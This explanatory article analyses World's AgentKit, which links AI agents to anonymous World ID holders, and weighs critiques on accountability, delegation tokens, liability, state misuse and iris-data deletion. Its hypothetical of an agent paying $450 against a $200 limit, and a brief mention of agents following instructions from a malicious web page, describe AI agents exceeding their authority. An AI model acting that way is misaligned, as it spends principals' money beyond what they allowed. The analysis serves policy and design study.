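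Bobsguide's *World Tackles AI Impersonation in Banking with World ID Launch at Money20/20* (2026) lists the aims as protection against AI impersonation, deepfake fraud and unauthorised transactions by agents. AgentKit alone doesn't prevent unauthorised transactions, because a thief with a genuine World ID could register an agent too. A search service may only need to know that some unique human is behind an agent, but a bank has to know that this human owns the account and has approved the payment. The bank would first have to link the anonymous identifier to a particular customer and then get that customer's approval for each payment or type of payment.

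FinWave Japan names OpenExchange, Bain Capital, VanEck Funds, Outtake and "Pentera Capital" as partners, none of which is a bank. "Pentera" is presumably a misspelling of Pantera Capital, which led World's token sale in July. Axios had already reported VanEck's integration in April. The partners are still exploring with World how banks and other financial firms might use the technology.

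## How AI governance researchers and commentators have responded

AgentKit rations free searches and hats. According to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans*, World hopes the toolkit will also become the accountability layer for an economy in which software increasingly makes transactions for people.

Critics dispute whether linking an agent to an anonymous human makes it accountable at all, and who should control the credential. Most of the research deals with personhood credentials or agent identity in general and does not discuss AgentKit. Direct responses to delegated World IDs come mainly from journalists and national security specialists.

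### Accountability without a name

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024), the white paper that Tobin South discussed with MIT News, makes the fullest case for anonymous accountability. It covers personhood credentials in general and endorses no particular design. Some of its authors had a stake in the subject. Steven Adler and Zoë Hitzig worked at OpenAI, and Eddy Lazzarin worked at the crypto arm of Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in World.

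Under the researchers' proposal, a service knows each credential holder only by a pseudonym. If someone's agent cheats other users and its owner does nothing about it, the service suspends the pseudonym. This penalizes the owner without revealing who they are, and they can't return with a new agent because it would have to present the same credential.

The credential can also expose agents that secretly share an owner. Adler and colleagues give the example of a buyer on an auction site who uses several personas to make very low offers, so that the seller thinks the item is worth little. The trick fails if the site can see that all the personas belong to one person, which it can do without learning who that person is.

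Some AI governance researchers and commentators expect verification to spread even if it is voluntary. Owners of trustworthy agents gain by proving that their agents act for a real person, so people come to suspect agents that offer no proof. That suspicion is justified only if nearly every honest owner can get a credential. Only about 18 million of the world's eight billion people have a World ID, so an unverified agent most likely belongs to somebody who has never had access to an Orb.

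AgentKit also falls short of the white paper's definition of a personhood credential. Under that definition, services must not be able to link a person's activity even if they collude, but AgentBook's shared identifier lets them do so. Credentials must also expire or require holders to prove themselves again periodically, and AgentBook's entries seem to do neither.

Adler and colleagues concede that suspension has limits. Many legal proposals would let someone harmed by an agent sue its principal, but the victim has to know whom to sue, and a personhood credential alone doesn't tell them. Nick Pickles, chief policy officer of Tools for Humanity, accepted much the same limit in a May interview with Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, for *Can This Orb Kill AI Bots?* (2026). He said a hair salon may only want to know that a human authorised the booking and that the agent isn't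 trying to grab every free appointment on the US East Coast. A medical provider would probably want to know which human authorised it. He expected commercial transactions to need some identity checking, and agents' trades and negotiations to need a legal framework for liability.

### Adding permissions to the link

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a fuller link between agent and principal. Their scheme, which also does not depend on World ID, uses three digital tokens. The first identifies the user and the second describes the agent. The user signs the third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and can specify what the agent may do, when its authority ends and how to check whether the user has withdrawn it. It can also specify where to log the agent's actions so that an investigator can trace them later.

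The scheme extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, protocols that already let people grant an app access to their calendar. That makes it easier to adopt but weakens privacy, because the company that confirms the user's identity, such as Google or Facebook, could track which services the user's agents visit. South and colleagues suggest giving the user a different pseudonym at each service, which would make the system more complicated.

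South also co-wrote the 2024 white paper, and the later work treats personhood credentials as a useful addition to authenticated delegation. The two are compatible but serve different purposes.

### An agent that overspends

Suppose someone tells an agent to buy two concert seats for no more than $200 in total. The agent has a valid World ID delegation and enough money in its wallet, and it pays $450.

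| | What AgentKit lets them establish | What the tokens of South and colleagues let them establish |
|---|---|---|
| The shop | A unique human registered this agent's wallet. The $200 limit is invisible. | Which user authorised which agent, and the $200 limit, in time to refuse the sale. |
| The user | The agent broke its instructions, if the user kept a record of them. | The user signed a $200 limit that the shop could have checked. |
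| A court | The wallet belongs to the agent of some verified human. Naming that human takes other evidence. | Who delegated, what they allowed, and whether the sale went beyond it. |

Suspension doesn't help in this case because the principal lost the money, and the shop, having been paid, has no reason to complain. An anonymous link doesn't protect principals from their own agents, though it gives services some protection against principals.

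Not knowing the buyer's name may matter less to a shop than not knowing what limits the user set for the agent. A shop that sends tickets to an email or home address often has a good idea who bought them, but it can't know about a limit that exists only in the user's conversation with the agent.

That gap matters under the law of agency. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, which South and colleagues discuss, a principal can be bound by an act they never allowed if a reasonable outsider thought the agent was allowed to perform it. A valid World ID could therefore help the shop against the user, since it suggests that a real person put the agent forward and doesn't show any restriction. A signed $200 limit would help the user instead. How courts will apply the doctrine to AI agents is still uncertain.

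An American model law on electronic transactions, adopted by 49 states, supports the same conclusion. If two parties agree on a security procedure and one skips it, the other may be able to avoid the consequences of an error the procedure would have caught. A shop that had agreed to check delegation tokens and didn't might have to give the money back.

All this assumes that the user set a numerical limit, but an instruction like "Get us good seats at a sensible price" contains none that a shop could check. South and colleagues suggest having an AI system translate such instructions into formal rules for the user to approve, but they admit that people who get too many approval requests stop reading them.

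A signed limit can also fail if nobody keeps a running total. The agent could send a $200 order to two shops at the same moment, and each would see a valid token. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe a remedy that their company, ChainIT, sells. The system sets the money aside from the budget before it approves a payment, then issues a credential that works once, for that exact transaction. The second order would fail because the budget would be empty. The paper reports no trial of this design.

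### Chains of agents, and payment schemes

The ticket buyer's agent might use a second agent to find seats, and that agent might use a third to pay. Each agent should pass on no more permissions than it has, and the user should be able to cancel the whole arrangement. A report from the Decentralized Identity Foundation lists these among the properties that people rely on when they share things in the physical world but that online systems don't fully support.

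*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviewed about 80 sources and found no production-ready standard that lets a service at the end of a chain of delegation trace permission back to the person who first gave it. OAuth 2.0 works well when permission is handed over once. A draft that aims to cover more of the problem still had "TODO Security" in its security section. The survey also found that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents.

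*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026), published in October, proposes tying an agent's actions to a human principal for a limited time. It lists overspending a budget as one of the threats. The work is a formal model, so it doesn't change the survey's conclusion about usable standards.

Otsuka and colleagues raise another objection that applies to every scheme here. A credential can show which agent is making a request, but a correctly identified agent can still go wrong a moment later, for example by following new instructions from a malicious web page. This is a good reason to have the shop or payment service enforce the spending limit, since a $200 cap would block a $450 purchase whatever led the agent to attempt it.

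World presents payment systems as complements to its own product, saying in a statement quoted in Biometric Update's *AI agents inspire Skynet comparisons with fresh skins more responsibility* that payments are "the 'how' of agentic commerce, but identity is the 'who'". The distinction is mostly fair, since a payment scheme has to establish that the payer approved a purchase, while World ID helps a shop count its buyers. Visa appears to be more a partner than a rival, as *The Orb’s Eye* (Annett, Keagle and Giordano, 2025) mentions a reported partnership between Visa and World. Google's A2A protocol, which helps agents find and talk to each other, leaves decisions about identity and permission to other systems.

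Payment schemes compete with World ID where a shop treats one card as one person. That test is weak because people can get several cards, and Adler and colleagues note that virtual cards defeat it. Companies that sell identity for agents are closer competitors. Singal (2026), in *Who verifies the verifier?*, reports that one of them, Indicio, wants to use verifiable credentials to give agents both a trusted identity and delegated authority. A bank that bought such a system would have little use for World ID unless it also needed to count unique humans.

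### The warning about hostile actors

In July 2025, Annett and colleagues warned that a hostile actor in control of AI agents with delegated World IDs could run clandestine operations, from cyber-espionage to influence campaigns. They were writing for an institute of the US National Defense University, but the views are their own. AgentKit came out more than eight months later.

As applied to espionage, the warning has little to do with World ID specifically, since a spy can run an agent without one. The credential would help a spy only if a service mistook proof that a human is behind an agent for proof of good character, and gave verified agents access to something sensitive. That would be a serious mistake, though not an unlikely one if companies start to market World ID as a general badge of trust.

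The warning is stronger for influence campaigns, which need many accounts. At the $20 rent assumed earlier, 10,000 verified accounts would cost a state only $200,000, and a government could also pressure its own citizens. Bateman asked about this, imagining a Russian spy who collects World IDs from other Russians or pays for them. Pickles replied that the company had seen people try to share World IDs and had added protections on the device and across the network. He declined to give details, so outsiders can't judge how well the protections would work against a state.

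Annett and colleagues recommend allowing people to delegate only to pre-approved, auditable agents, with human control as the default and a check for unusual behaviour. Auditing would help after an attack. Pre-approval looks less useful, because a hostile actor can give harmful instructions to an approved agent. It would also require somebody to decide which agents qualify, and would probably exclude people who run modified open-source agents at home.

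### Who should control the credential

Divya Siddarth, founder of the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project and another co-author of the 2024 white paper, has given World ID qualified support. She told TIME in 2025 that the internet will inevitably need some system of this kind. She thinks the important question is whether it protects privacy or becomes a centralised "security nightmare". She said World ID had some issues but that "something in this direction is necessary".

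This supports the direction more than the company. The white paper she co-wrote warns that a credential's issuer gains power over its users, especially when the issuer is not an elected government with checks on its actions. It also warns that a cryptocurrency tied to the credential may complicate the financial relationship between issuer and holder, and both warnings apply to World.

Billy Perrigo, who wrote the TIME article, observed that delegation may be changing the project's purpose from proving who is human to providing infrastructure that helps authorised agents spread. On the podcast Computer Says Maybe, he called World ID "the rails" for agents and said he found the change ironic. Snow made the same complaint more sharply when AgentKit launched, writing that the company was "now helping bots borrow a person's humanity."

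Perrigo has a point that delegation probably increases the number of agents as well as making them easier to manage, because a site that would have insisted on a human visitor can now accept an agent instead. Blania could answer that he always expected AI systems to act across the internet, but that doesn't change this effect. Alix Dunn, the host of Computer Says Maybe, suspected that schemes like this replace constraints on agents themselves. That seems too strong, since a service can use AgentKit and still demand limits on what agents do.

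Altman's double role makes the shift look worse. Perrigo argued that Altman has an incentive to see more agents online because they are OpenAI's business. TIME also raised the concern that Altman could gain significant influence over one of the main defences against products like his own. OpenAI may also become a customer for the Orb. Snow reported that OpenAI was considering a social network that would keep bots out, possibly with the Orb or Apple's Face ID.

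So far there is no sign that World favours OpenAI's agents. It opened AgentKit to OpenAI's Codex and to Claude Code, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, at the same time. The conflict of interest would matter more if World ID became hard to avoid, because World could then use its terms to decide which agents get access.

### What decentralisation would change

In reply, Altman told TIME that it would be bad for an early group to keep a lot of control over the protocol, and that decentralisation would prevent this. Tools for Humanity has promised to hand control to users over time. It would remain a for-profit company and could charge platforms that use World ID, but others could build competing apps or even competing Orbs. In its 2023 white paper, the company called community governance perhaps "the most formidable challenge of the entire project." Perrigo was sceptical on the podcast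 because Altman has a record of revising promises, as when OpenAI moved away from its original nonprofit form.

When Bateman raised the danger of bribed employees and state hackers, Pickles pointed out that the system is designed to leave the company no copy of anyone's images. The designs of the Orb and the zero-knowledge proof software are open, outside experts have audited the system, and an earlier Orb went to the hacker conference DEF CON. McConvey (2026) reports in *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs* that World also released an open-source toolkit in September for proving things such as age.

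These answers, like the splitting of iris codes among several servers, address the fear of data theft well but do little to settle who makes the rules. Anyone can read open code, but that doesn't give them a vote on fees, which rival Orbs the network recognises, or what happens to someone it wrongly turns away. Dunn objected that citizens have rights against a state, while customers of a company have little recourse. Pickles told Bateman that he expects a range of solutions, with some countries combining government and private systems.

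Adler and colleagues also favour several issuers, each giving a person one credential. This would weaken any single issuer's power, but it would also let a person with several credentials claim several people's share of the tickets. A shop therefore has a reason to accept only one issuer, and a monopoly could form this way without anyone planning it.

### The dispute over deletion

World has faced bans or investigations in at least ten countries, by Snow's count. In a dispute over a central part of the design, German regulators found "fundamental data protection issues" and ordered the company to let European users delete their iris data completely. When TIME reported this in May 2025, Tools for Humanity had appealed and the regulator was reassessing its decision.

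A user who asks for deletion loses the iris code on their phone, but the pieces stored on servers remain. The company argues that these pieces are anonymous and therefore no longer personal data. Yet the system would still recognise that user if they returned to an Orb. In TIME, Perrigo called this "what feels like a sleight of hand".

The company's chief privacy officer, Damien Kieran, replied that full deletion would destroy the rule of one ID per person. Someone suspended from a platform could delete their data, enrol again and return as a new person. They could also collect the free cryptocurrency twice.

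Kieran is right about the consequence. Suspension punishes an anonymous principal only if that person can't get a second credential, so the case for accountability depends on records that people can't erase. World can't solve this by keeping only the records of suspended users, because its privacy protections are meant to stop it from knowing whom a site has suspended. Retaining biometric data only during live verification, as Annett and colleagues urge, would leave the Orb with nothing to compare a newcomer against. None of this settles whether the data is personal under European law. If the German order stands, World may have to choose between full deletion and a lasting limit of one ID per person in Europe.
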